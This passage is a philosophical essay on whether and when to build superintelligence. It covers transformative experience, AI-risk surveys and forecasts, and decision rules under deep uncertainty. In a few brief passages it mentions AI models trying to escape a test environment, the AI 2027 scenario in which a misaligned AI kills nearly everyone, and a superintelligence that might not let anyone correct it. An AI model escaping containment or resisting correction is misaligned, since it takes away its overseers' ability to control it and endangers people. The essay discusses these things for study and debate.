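"Rational" here means rational by the person's own values. Lyreskog and McKeown illustrate the first premise with a game show. A contestant who wants money must pick one of two closed boxes, knowing only that one is orange and fluffy and the other purple and shiny. This gives the contestant no reason to prefer either box, but picking one anyway is not irrational. The premise therefore shows only that people may lack a reason to choose enhancement, not that they would be wrong to choose it.

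The second premise is true more or less by definition, so the argument depends on whether any real enhancement fits the definition. Learning to swim doesn't, because a beginner can watch swimmers and ask them about it. Seeing the Earth from space may, since astronauts often describe a profound change in outlook, and hearing earlier astronauts' reports doesn't seem to have made it less profound for later ones. Lyreskog and McKeown think extreme enhancements are even harder to foresee, since nobody has ever had an IQ of 500, merged with other minds into a hive mind, or felt for all strangers what people feel for their families. The third premise is plausible for changes this large, but much less so for a better memory.

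Lyreskog and McKeown suggest that someone can rationally refuse an enhancement because they already know what life without it is like, though they admit that one might need to understand both options to choose either. Their suggestion gives less support to never building superintelligence, because the world would keep changing without it, and the people of 2200 might find an unenhanced future almost as unfamiliar as a post-human one. Lyreskog and McKeown also don't want to ban transformative enhancements, since people are free to become parents or fly to the Moon. They would prefer to give people considering enhancement better support in deciding.

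### From one person to a whole species

People can decide using impersonal evidence about how others have fared, but Paul objects that this leaves out what they most want to consider, which is what the new life would be like for them. A government planning a vaccination programme has no inner point of view, and we want it to use impersonal evidence. Paul's objection is therefore much weaker for public choices.

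Choosing for the whole species is harder in other ways. A person who accepts the vampire's bite takes the risk personally, but a choice for the species would bind people who object to it and create beings whom nobody could consult beforehand. Parents of deaf children face a similar problem, since surgeons usually fit cochlear implants before the age of three, when the child is too young to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person who grew up in a deaf community could not easily say that a hearing life would have been better, nor could a hearing person easily say that about a deaf life, because each life would have produced a very different person.

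This is close to what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If a decision creates someone whose life is worth living, it is hard to say the decision harmed them, even if a different decision would have created a happier person instead. So post-humans could be glad to exist even if we had chosen badly.

The kind of post-human outcome also matters. If people upload themselves or redesign their own brains, they go through the change, and Paul's puzzle about present and future selves applies. If AI systems take over, no human becomes one of them, so people would have to judge lives they will never live.

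Lyreskog and McKeown leave social reasons mostly aside, but they think that if an enhancement isn't rational for the person who undergoes it, that weakens the case that it's good for society. This seems too strong. They cite philosophers who argue that humanity needs moral enhancement to avoid destroying itself, and whether that argument is right doesn't depend on what it feels like to be enhanced.

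### Evidence from other people

The most direct reply to Paul is that we can estimate how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) imagine a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. Entry is free, and visitors have an experience inside that they have almost certainly never had before. Thousands of people have tried it and all of them greatly valued it, so even a first-time visitor has excellent reason to go in. Similarly, people who have never spent a year in solitary confinement know that they should avoid it. Dougherty and colleagues name three sources of such knowledge: what other people report, how they behave, and our own partly similar experiences.

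Pettigrew shows how to put this kind of evidence into the usual expected-value calculation. One lists the values the unknown experience might have and gives each a probability. If life as an upload might be worth +50, 0 or −100, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its expected value is 25 + 0 − 20 = 5. The method is sound, but its result is only as reliable as the evidence behind the probabilities. If the last two probabilities were swapped, the expected value would be −5.

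Research on human experience gives some support to Paul's critics. Villiger's review of the debate, *Transformative Experience* (2024), cites a meta-analysis in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. But Villiger also reports that people with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people imagine their own would be with those conditions. So outsiders can misjudge a life even when they share a language and a biology with the person living it.

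For post-human lives, we lack the main source of evidence, which is testimony from those who have lived them. Thousands of customers can report on the Mystery Closet, but nobody has yet lived as an upload and reported back. Early testimony might also be unreliable, because developers can train an AI system to describe itself as happy, and an engineer who edits an upload could edit its opinion of being edited. Testimony would be stronger evidence if nobody had shaped it and the witness's behaviour matched it, for example if uploads who were free to stop their programs kept running them.

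### Choosing in order to find out

Paul answers that you should ask whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. You can want to discover this without knowing whether the experience is good. Roden's conclusion is somewhat similar, since he too recommends going ahead in order to learn.

This answer has won few supporters. Villiger sets out three objections. First, if the unknown quality of the experience can outweigh everything else, it should be able to outweigh the value of discovery too. Second, the value of discovery is hard to classify. If it comes from having the experience, it is as unknown as the rest, and if it doesn't, Paul has no reason to base the decision on it alone. Third, a wish for discovery can't help anyone choose between two transformative options. Another problem is that other people may suffer for the sake of the discovery. Someone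 who has a child mainly out of curiosity seems to show too little concern for the child, and curiosity would be an even poorer reason for exposing eight billion people to a risk of extinction.

### Could a mind be wholly unintelligible?

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a reason to think that post-humans could not be completely beyond our understanding. To recognize that a creature has beliefs or a language, we have to make sense of much of what it says and does by finding it mostly reasonable and mostly right about its surroundings. If we could interpret nothing, we would have no grounds for thinking there was a mind to interpret, so the idea of a mind with a totally alien way of thinking makes no sense.

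In an early outline, Roden replies that this shows at most that somebody could interpret post-humans, not that we could. In the 2013 paper he is more hopeful. If humans have no essence, then there is no fixed limit on what they can understand, and technology might help them understand more. By 2018 he was taking seriously a darker possibility, a "hyperplastic" agent that can alter any detail of its own structure. If nobody can read a mind's beliefs and desires from its physical state, such an agent could not tell what it would believe or want after altering itself. It would have no use for the ideas of belief and desire, and we could not use them to interpret it. Roden concedes that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in a world like ours.

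Davidson's argument makes total unintelligibility less likely, but we could understand what a being wants without knowing whether its life is good. We might learn that a swarm mind wants to find larger prime numbers and still not know whether it enjoys finding one, or whether anything is lost if it stops.

### What we can judge from outside

People can evaluate some experiences without having had them or being able to imagine them. Almost nobody knows what it's like to be eaten alive by sharks, but it is obviously rational to avoid it. Daoust (2021), in *Transformative Experiences, Rational Decisions and Shark Attacks*, notes that Paul accepts this. Mosquera and Campbell (2020), in *Transformative Experience and the Shark Problem*, argue that accepting it creates a problem for her. If we can rank horrible experiences without grasping them, but can't do the same for other experiences, there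 must be an implausible break somewhere between the two. In a long series of unfamiliar experiences, each slightly less awful than the one before, it would be strange if we could judge one with confidence and know nothing about the value of the next.

We can judge two post-human outcomes without knowing what post-human experience is like. A universe in which every being is in constant agony would be terrible, whatever that agony feels like to them. A universe with no minds would have no experience for us to be ignorant of. It would contain neither suffering nor any of the good that the future might have held.

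It is harder to tell which kind of post-human future we are looking at than to judge it once we know. A galaxy full of busy machines could be a flourishing civilization, or it could contain no more experience than a galaxy of rocks. An unfamiliar mind might also be in pain without showing it in a way we recognize.

Even so, a few firm judgements at the extremes can settle some choices. Suppose a safeguard moves 5 percentage points of probability from universal agony to some strange future that nobody can evaluate. The safeguard is an improvement, since the strange future is very unlikely to be worse than universal agony. The same reasoning is weaker for extinction, because a future we can't evaluate might be worse than an empty one. It also doesn't tell us whether the strange future would be better than a world in which humans never built superintelligence. For that comparison, we would need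 to know how good the strange future was, not just that universal agony was worse.

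## How good are the forecasts of what superintelligence would bring?

Even when we can judge an extreme outcome such as extinction, we still need to know how likely it is. People have tried to estimate this by surveying AI researchers, running forecasting tournaments, extending trends, writing scenarios and modelling economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods for RAND, an American policy research organization. Language models wrote most of the draft, and the human team checked and revised it. The review is mainly about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, where AGI means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It finds that forecasts of every kind now put AGI's arrival earlier than they used to. But very few forecasts can be checked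 yet, so it's hard to tell how far to trust any method.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that a forecast may be accurate and still be of little help to decision-makers. A government told that an event has a 20 per cent chance also needs to know whether its actions would change that figure. Most forecasts give a single probability of catastrophe, whereas an advance assessment needs one for building superintelligence soon and another for waiting.

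### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, the group behind the pinball calculation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

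AI Impacts asked survey respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2042. When the question was instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Jobs are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why. Many respondents probably have no settled forecast, and the wording of the question affects their answers.

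In the most quoted question, respondents estimated the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was about 18 per cent. About a quarter of respondents gave 25 per cent or more. The question covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. Two researchers could therefore expect the same post-human outcome and give different answers because only one counts it as severe disempowerment.

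Critics say the question puts the idea of extinction into respondents' heads. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey for this reason, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Another study put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry (Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is compatible with the 2023 survey's results, because someone can put extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. In AI Impacts' own survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, and 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Katja Grace, who leads the survey,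 replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate its methods, perhaps partly because her group described them too briefly.

Answers also depend on who is in the sample. At a 2026 summit on existential security, 59 attendees gave a median probability of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Commenters on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* warned of selection effects, since people who think the danger is remote seldom become leaders in AI safety. Asking language models doesn't avoid this problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 models, whose median answer was 10.0 per cent. Nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas human researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 100. The models learned from much of the same writing, quite possibly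 including reports of the surveys, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey appears to be one by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 people online from 1 to 9 October. All had published or contributed to papers on AI, some of them preprints, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow development of the most powerful models and 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause (Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*). Even with a random sample of 103, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the true share could be below half. In 2024 AI Impacts had found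 that 34 per cent preferred faster progress and 34 per cent slower. Opinion may have shifted since, but the results could also differ because Cybernews asked different people a different question.

About 22 per cent of the Cybernews respondents thought that AGI already existed, while 52 per cent thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive is therefore about what the term means, as Sarma and colleagues also found.

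### Tournaments and panels

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by giving participants time, people to argue with and a reason to be accurate. In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

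The AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 12 per cent and the superforecasters' was about 2 per cent. The two groups debated for months, but the gap hardly narrowed. The experts knew more about AI, but people who fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its risks. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, but they earned them on questions for which history offers many similar cases.

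The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and published its first results in November 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how, in May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel for the chance of the same kind of catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 in the slow scenario and 10 per cent in the rapid one.

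These forecasts come closer than the others to what an advance assessment needs, but they don't show the effect of deciding to wait. Progress might be slow because of technical obstacles or because governments had agreed to hold the technology back and check it, and the second case could be safer. The figure for rapid progress is also no higher than the 12 per cent that experts gave in 2022 without any assumption about speed. Different people gave the two figures, so the comparison may reflect who was asked more than any change in the risk.

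| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| Attendees of a summit on existential security, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
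| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

Expert panels' forecasts are hard to reconcile even for nearer and smaller harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see one another's views. For each of 18 kinds of AI risk, they gave at least a 10 per cent chance that, on present trends, it would cause harm such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one causing such harm would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. Yet the institute's panel gave no more than about a one-in-four chance that a single AI-driven event would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion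 in damage by 2031, which is a lower threshold. Both panels can be right only if the 18 risks overlap heavily or the panels count harms very differently.

Even careful forecasters can give a misleading number. The Forecasting Research Institute's launch report originally presented 23 per cent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario most closely matched actual progress. An expert who was certain progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25 per cent. The institute corrected the wording after a critic spotted the problem, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

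### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation depends less on anyone's opinion. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled people need for the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In 2025 METR found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was nearly five hours. At that rate, three more doublings would bring it to about 40 hours, a working week, in the second half of 2027.

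Anthropic reported a figure of 40 hours much sooner, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Anthropic compared the model with human researchers, so its figure may not measure quite the same thing as METR's. But METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was already above the trend.

Sarma and colleagues think some trends are informative, notably those in computing power and investment. Their analysis assumes that AI investment and progress will continue, and they list things that could stop either, including a technical plateau, regulation and tighter credit. Even if the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete holds, we can't use it to predict how a system that can finish a year's work would affect the people around it.

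### *AI 2027*

Scenario writers try to fill that gap with detailed stories. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose AI agents take over its coding and then its research. Researchers find signs that the newest system is misaligned, and a small committee must decide whether to continue. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and makes its systems safer, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

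*AI 2027*'s authors always said that their dates were uncertain, and around the beginning of 2026 they moved their forecast for fully automated coding from about 2027 to the early 2030s. The later date doesn't refute the story's order of events, which could happen more slowly, but the story doesn't test that order either. It links a decision to its results, as an advance assessment must, but the slowdown turns out better because the authors judged that it would. Each added detail also makes the story less likely to be entirely right, as with Hanson's account of the ems.

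Sarma and colleagues recommend using all AGI forecasts rather like scenarios. They note that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. This is good advice for a government that must cope with whatever AI companies do. It's less helpful to those deciding whether to build superintelligence, because they would be causing the event as well as preparing for it. A planner can prepare for both endings of *AI 2027*, but a developer would want to know how much more likely the bad one becomes if the company keeps building.

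### Models of growth

Economists approach the speed of an intelligence explosion with equations. In a simple version, *A* is the level of AI technology, *c* is a constant, and AI systems do all the research themselves:

d*A*/d*t* = *cAᵖ*.

The exponent *p* combines two effects. Better AI does more research, which pushes *p* up, but new ideas become harder to find as people and machines use up the easy ones, which pushes it down. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

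- If *p* = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and the tenth takes about three and a half years.
- If *p* = 1, every doubling takes a year.
- If *p* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. The tenth takes about three and a half months, and *A* would become infinite in under eight years.

Nothing real becomes infinite, so in the last case the model must break down somewhere, perhaps when developers run out of chips, electricity or time for experiments. *p* is difficult to measure, yet a small change in it makes the difference between an explosion and a gradual slowdown.

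*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* fits models of this kind to data, but its authors find the result uncertain and turn to other evidence. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though the authors think this is probably too high. In a test of decisions about AI research, the same model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. These results make faster progress more plausible, but they don't settle whether *p* is above 1. A growth model also leaves out who would own the new wealth and whether people would survive to benefit from it.

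### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-range predictions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had estimated a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had estimated 8.6 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI, the superforecasters by more. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that could be scored, which covered many subjects.

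*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents can already do both. In 2016 researchers expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2061, and by 2024 they expected it by 2042. Forecasters who expect to move a date earlier should do so at once, so a good forecaster should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier. But most of the change came in a single jump between 2022 and 2023, which may reflect one surprise rather than a tendency to forecast dates that are too late.

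People inside the companies have been surprised too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. One of them, Stephanie Chan, wrote that the speed of progress surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Forecasts have also erred in the other direction. *AI 2027* originally gave dates that its forecasters later decided were too early.

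Sarma and colleagues regard the general shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because it appears across independent methods. But the methods are only partly independent, because survey respondents, market traders and modellers all see the same new systems and read one another's forecasts. A single impressive product can therefore shift all their forecasts at once.

### Questions that can be scored only once

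We can judge a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the hundreds of days when they gave a 10 per cent chance of rain. We have no such record for forecasts of human extinction. Suppose that one forecaster gives extinction a 10 per cent chance this century and another gives it 1 per cent. If humanity dies out, no human will be left to check the forecasts. If humanity survives, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so the evidence will favour the second by a factor of only 1.1, after a wait of more than 70 years.

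A good record on short-range questions might still help us judge long-range forecasts if the same skill applied to both. The institute found no clear sign that it does. People who had been more accurate about the years up to 2025 were neither more nor less worried about the long run. The record is most useful for checking assumptions that short and long forecasts share, such as the speed of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated that speed in 2022, and the 2026 panel thinks that rapid progress makes catastrophe about five times as likely. If the panel is right, the superforecasters' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were probably too low as well.

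Forecasts of life after humans would be even harder to score. Tournament organizers can check a forecast that a tenth of humanity will die by counting deaths, but they can't check a forecast that uploaded minds will live well unless everyone agrees how to tell. The questions in the main surveys and panels are therefore about catastrophe, and even perfect answers would leave out most of what matters. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the other 90 per cent could include a flourishing post-human civilization, a dull one, or a world much like ours.

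### An old belief in progress?

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly because they disagree on three non-technical questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Experts on neural networks have no special authority on the last two. If this is right, a survey of AI researchers partly records beliefs about history that they picked up from others.

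Fisher and Severini trace these beliefs back more than a century. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later predicted that progress would become a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but claims that new ones take over so reliably that progress as a whole stays exponential. He says this will lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who call such a transformation inevitable, as Vinge did, from those who call it only likely, as Bostrom does. They suspect that the second group has kept some of the first group's assumptions.

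Forecasters have good answers to the charge of blind faith in progress. They give probabilities, and researchers' estimates vary too widely to express a shared faith. Adams extended a single curve for 120 years, whereas METR projects a measured trend a few years ahead and can soon find out whether it was wrong. Blind faith should also have led forecasters to predict advances too early, but most of their recent errors were in predicting them too late. These answers are stronger for the next few years than for 2100, by which time any trend may have changed. Sarma and colleagues accept part of the criticism, since they want historians of technology and other outsiders to join in forecasting.

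The criticism is strongest when a forecast depends on what people will choose. Fisher and Severini note that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. If every company thinks its rivals will build superintelligence anyway, each has a reason to hurry, and belief in the prediction helps make it true. Even the AI Futures Project, which now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, thinks that people cannot prevent it altogether, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Trends in computing power cannot justify ruling out the option of never building it.

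## How should one choose when the probabilities are not known?

After months of debate in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Such disagreement is a sign of deep uncertainty, in which informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds that they may also disagree about how the parts of a system affect one another and how to value the results. People who argue about superintelligence disagree about all four.

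The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes uncertainty, where people can list the outcomes but not give them reliable probabilities, from ignorance, where they can't even complete the list. Most decision rules deal only with uncertainty, so we start with an invented example of it. Suppose building superintelligence will turn out either well, worth +100, or badly, worth −300, and never building it is worth 0. Waiting subtracts 5 from the value of the final outcome. Assume for now that waiting also reveals how building would turn out, so people then build only if it will turn out well.

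| | If building would go well | If building would go badly |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | +100 | −300 |
| Wait, then decide | +95 | −5 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |

### Acting on a best guess

The standard advice is to settle on a probability anyway and choose the option with the highest expected value. If the bad case has a probability of 0.2, the expected values are 20 for building now, 75 for waiting and 0 for never building, so waiting is the best choice under this rule.

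This rule always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on a probability that nobody can defend. If waiting weren't possible, building would be better than never building only if the probability of the bad case were below 25 per cent. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 25 per cent or more. Researchers with the same values could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

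### Using a range of probabilities

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explores the idea that when the evidence doesn't favour one probability over others, a rational person should keep all of them in play. Suppose the evidence allows any probability of the bad case from 5 to 40 per cent. Building now is then worth anything from +80 to −60. If the only alternative is never to build, the verdict depends on how one turns a range into a decision, and Greaves considers three ways:

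- **Liberal:** an option is permissible unless some alternative beats it at every probability in the range. Both building and never building are permissible.
- **Restrictive:** an option is permissible only if no alternative beats it at any probability in the range. Neither is permissible.
- **Supervaluational:** when the probabilities disagree, there is no fact of the matter about whether an option is permissible.

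None of these is much help to someone who has to choose. But if people can wait and learn the truth, waiting has the highest expected value at every probability in the range and is the best choice under all three rules. In fact, waiting is best at any probability between about 1.7 and 95 per cent. Someone confident in a much lower figure, such as the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction, would build now, because they would lose more from the delay than they would gain from the protection.

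### Judging by the worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In the table, the worst results are −300, −5 and 0, so maximin selects never building. The rule needs no probabilities, but it can lead to absurd choices. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second is 99 per cent likely to yield 15.

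The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to certain situations. Gardiner (2004) took three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and later added a fourth:

1. People don't know the probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them. This is probably true of superintelligence.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
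3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results. Extinction is one, but the cautious option's own worst result also has to be acceptable.
4. The outcomes considered are realistic. Hopster (2021) likewise argues that precaution shouldn't be a response to any catastrophe someone can dream up. OpenAI's models have tried to escape from a test environment, which makes a loss of control more credible than a mere story would, though it is a long way from there to extinction.

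The second condition is the most problematic. Gardiner argued that climate change meets it because stabilizing emissions would cost only about 2 per cent of world production. People who forgo superintelligence might give up far more. A patient with an incurable disease may care a great deal about a possible cure, and on the impersonal view the potential gains include trillions of good lives. Many people therefore couldn't accept the condition, though someone content with an ordinary human future could.

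Extinction may be so bad that no gain could make up for risking it, but that idea is hard to turn into a workable rule. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves impossibility results that show how difficult it is to combine precautionary rules with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's attempt to capture precaution in one rule, arguing that the varied practices used in navigation fit our intuitions better.

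*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. People may think that unknown probabilities call for pessimism, or they may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds. Better forecasts would weaken only the first reason.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, finds that maximin is often too conservative and describes an alternative, minimax regret. An option's regret is how far its result falls short of the best result available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the table, the largest regret is 300 for building now, 100 for never building and 5 for waiting, so the rule favours waiting. This holds only if the test done while waiting never misses a bad case.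 If it could miss one, waiting could end at −305, and the rule would favour never building, however unlikely the miss.

### Strategies that hold up in many futures

In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes a method in which analysts start with a proposed strategy rather than a forecast. They use computers to test the strategy against a great many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails, then revise it and test it again. Lempert contrasts this with the usual order of "predict then act". A robust strategy does reasonably well in most futures, even if another strategy would do better in the most likely one.

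Waiting looks robust in the table because it is best across a wide range of probabilities. A serious analysis would also include futures in which a less careful country builds first, or in which developers learn nothing useful from years of research. Waiting alone would fail in those futures, so analysts might combine it with an agreement between countries or a date for reviewing progress. Under this method, building now would be the better choice only if people could correct the system afterwards.

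*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar thinking to the United States. It recommends measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep the country's long-term options open. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, so it helps a government cope with any of the three options but not choose among them.

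Robust methods depend on people being able to adjust a strategy as they learn more. A city can add height to a flood wall that turns out to be too low, but a superintelligence may not let anyone correct it. Another limit is that computers can test a strategy only against futures that someone has thought to describe.

### Are we clueless?

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that our ignorance of the future goes much deeper. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) summarizes his argument. Many important acts, and a great many that seem trivial, affect which people will exist, and therefore everything those people and their descendants do. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total, so they give us almost no evidence about which act will have the best consequences overall.

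Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some couple conceives a child, and therefore which child they have. The effects don't fade with time, and they probably won't cancel out, because the sum of many random effects tends to move further from zero as more are added. So the chance that helping her makes the world better in the end is only about one half.

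We can still choose by expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping her does. These effects cancel in expectation, so only the benefit to her remains.

This reply relies on the principle of indifference, the rule of giving equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Applied without limits, the principle leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of 1/2, but dividing them into ten colours gives it 1/10. Greaves thinks a restricted version must be right, even if nobody has yet stated it exactly. Mason (2004) argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* that we need the principle to reason about what to do, although we can't defend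 it independently.

Decisions about superintelligence belong to a harder class of cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, we have specific reasons to expect one option to have better long-term effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no agreed way to weigh them. Malaria nets, for instance, save children's lives but also affect population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Similarly, delaying superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer but may also let a more reckless developer build it first. These considerations are too different to cancel out by symmetry.

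Greaves also gives a reason not to be overwhelmed. Decisions about going to war, choosing a career and having a child have the same structure. Most people manage to make them without concluding that they have no idea what to do, and accept that part of the judgement is arbitrary.

Recent work concentrates on outcomes that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2026), in another essay called *Cluelessness*, argues roughly as follows:

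1. To prefer one act for the good of everyone it affects, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would judge it better.
2. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our picture is that coarse for every act.
4. So impartial concern for everyone gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other.

One reply is that the good and bad surprises should cancel out, since we don't know which will be larger. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the balance doesn't make it exactly even, because discovering one unexpected consequence should change what we expect of the rest. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects to the third premise because nobody has shown how clear a picture must be to support a best guess. A critic can fairly ask for that threshold, since we make ordinary decisions without foreseeing everything.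 DiGiovanni says the picture is too unclear when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details.

One commenter under the essay argues that if we really are clueless, no option is better than any other, so we lose nothing by acting as though we weren't. But DiGiovanni's argument leaves other reasons in place, such as honesty and compassion, and these could count against an option. For example, someone might object to exposing people to a risk of death without their consent, whatever the effects a million years from now.

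These arguments are most troubling on the impersonal view, which requires us to compare futures lasting millions or billions of years. A person-affecting judgement needs forecasts only for as long as people now alive might live. Cluelessness is also no special reason never to build superintelligence, since we are just as ignorant of where that would lead.

### How one fact can reverse a verdict

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, describes a crucial consideration as a fact or argument that would overturn our main conclusion about what to do. He gives the example of a hiker who is carefully adjusting a route by compass and then notices that the magnet has come loose, which makes all the adjustments worthless.

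Several of them in a row can reverse a verdict again and again. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology:

- Fund it, because it could improve medicine and produce clean energy.
- Don't, because terrorists could use it to make weapons.
- Do, because otherwise irresponsible people will develop it first.
- Don't, because responsible people are already ahead, and extra money would leave less time to prepare.
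- Do, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project begins, and a project that begins earlier will take longer.
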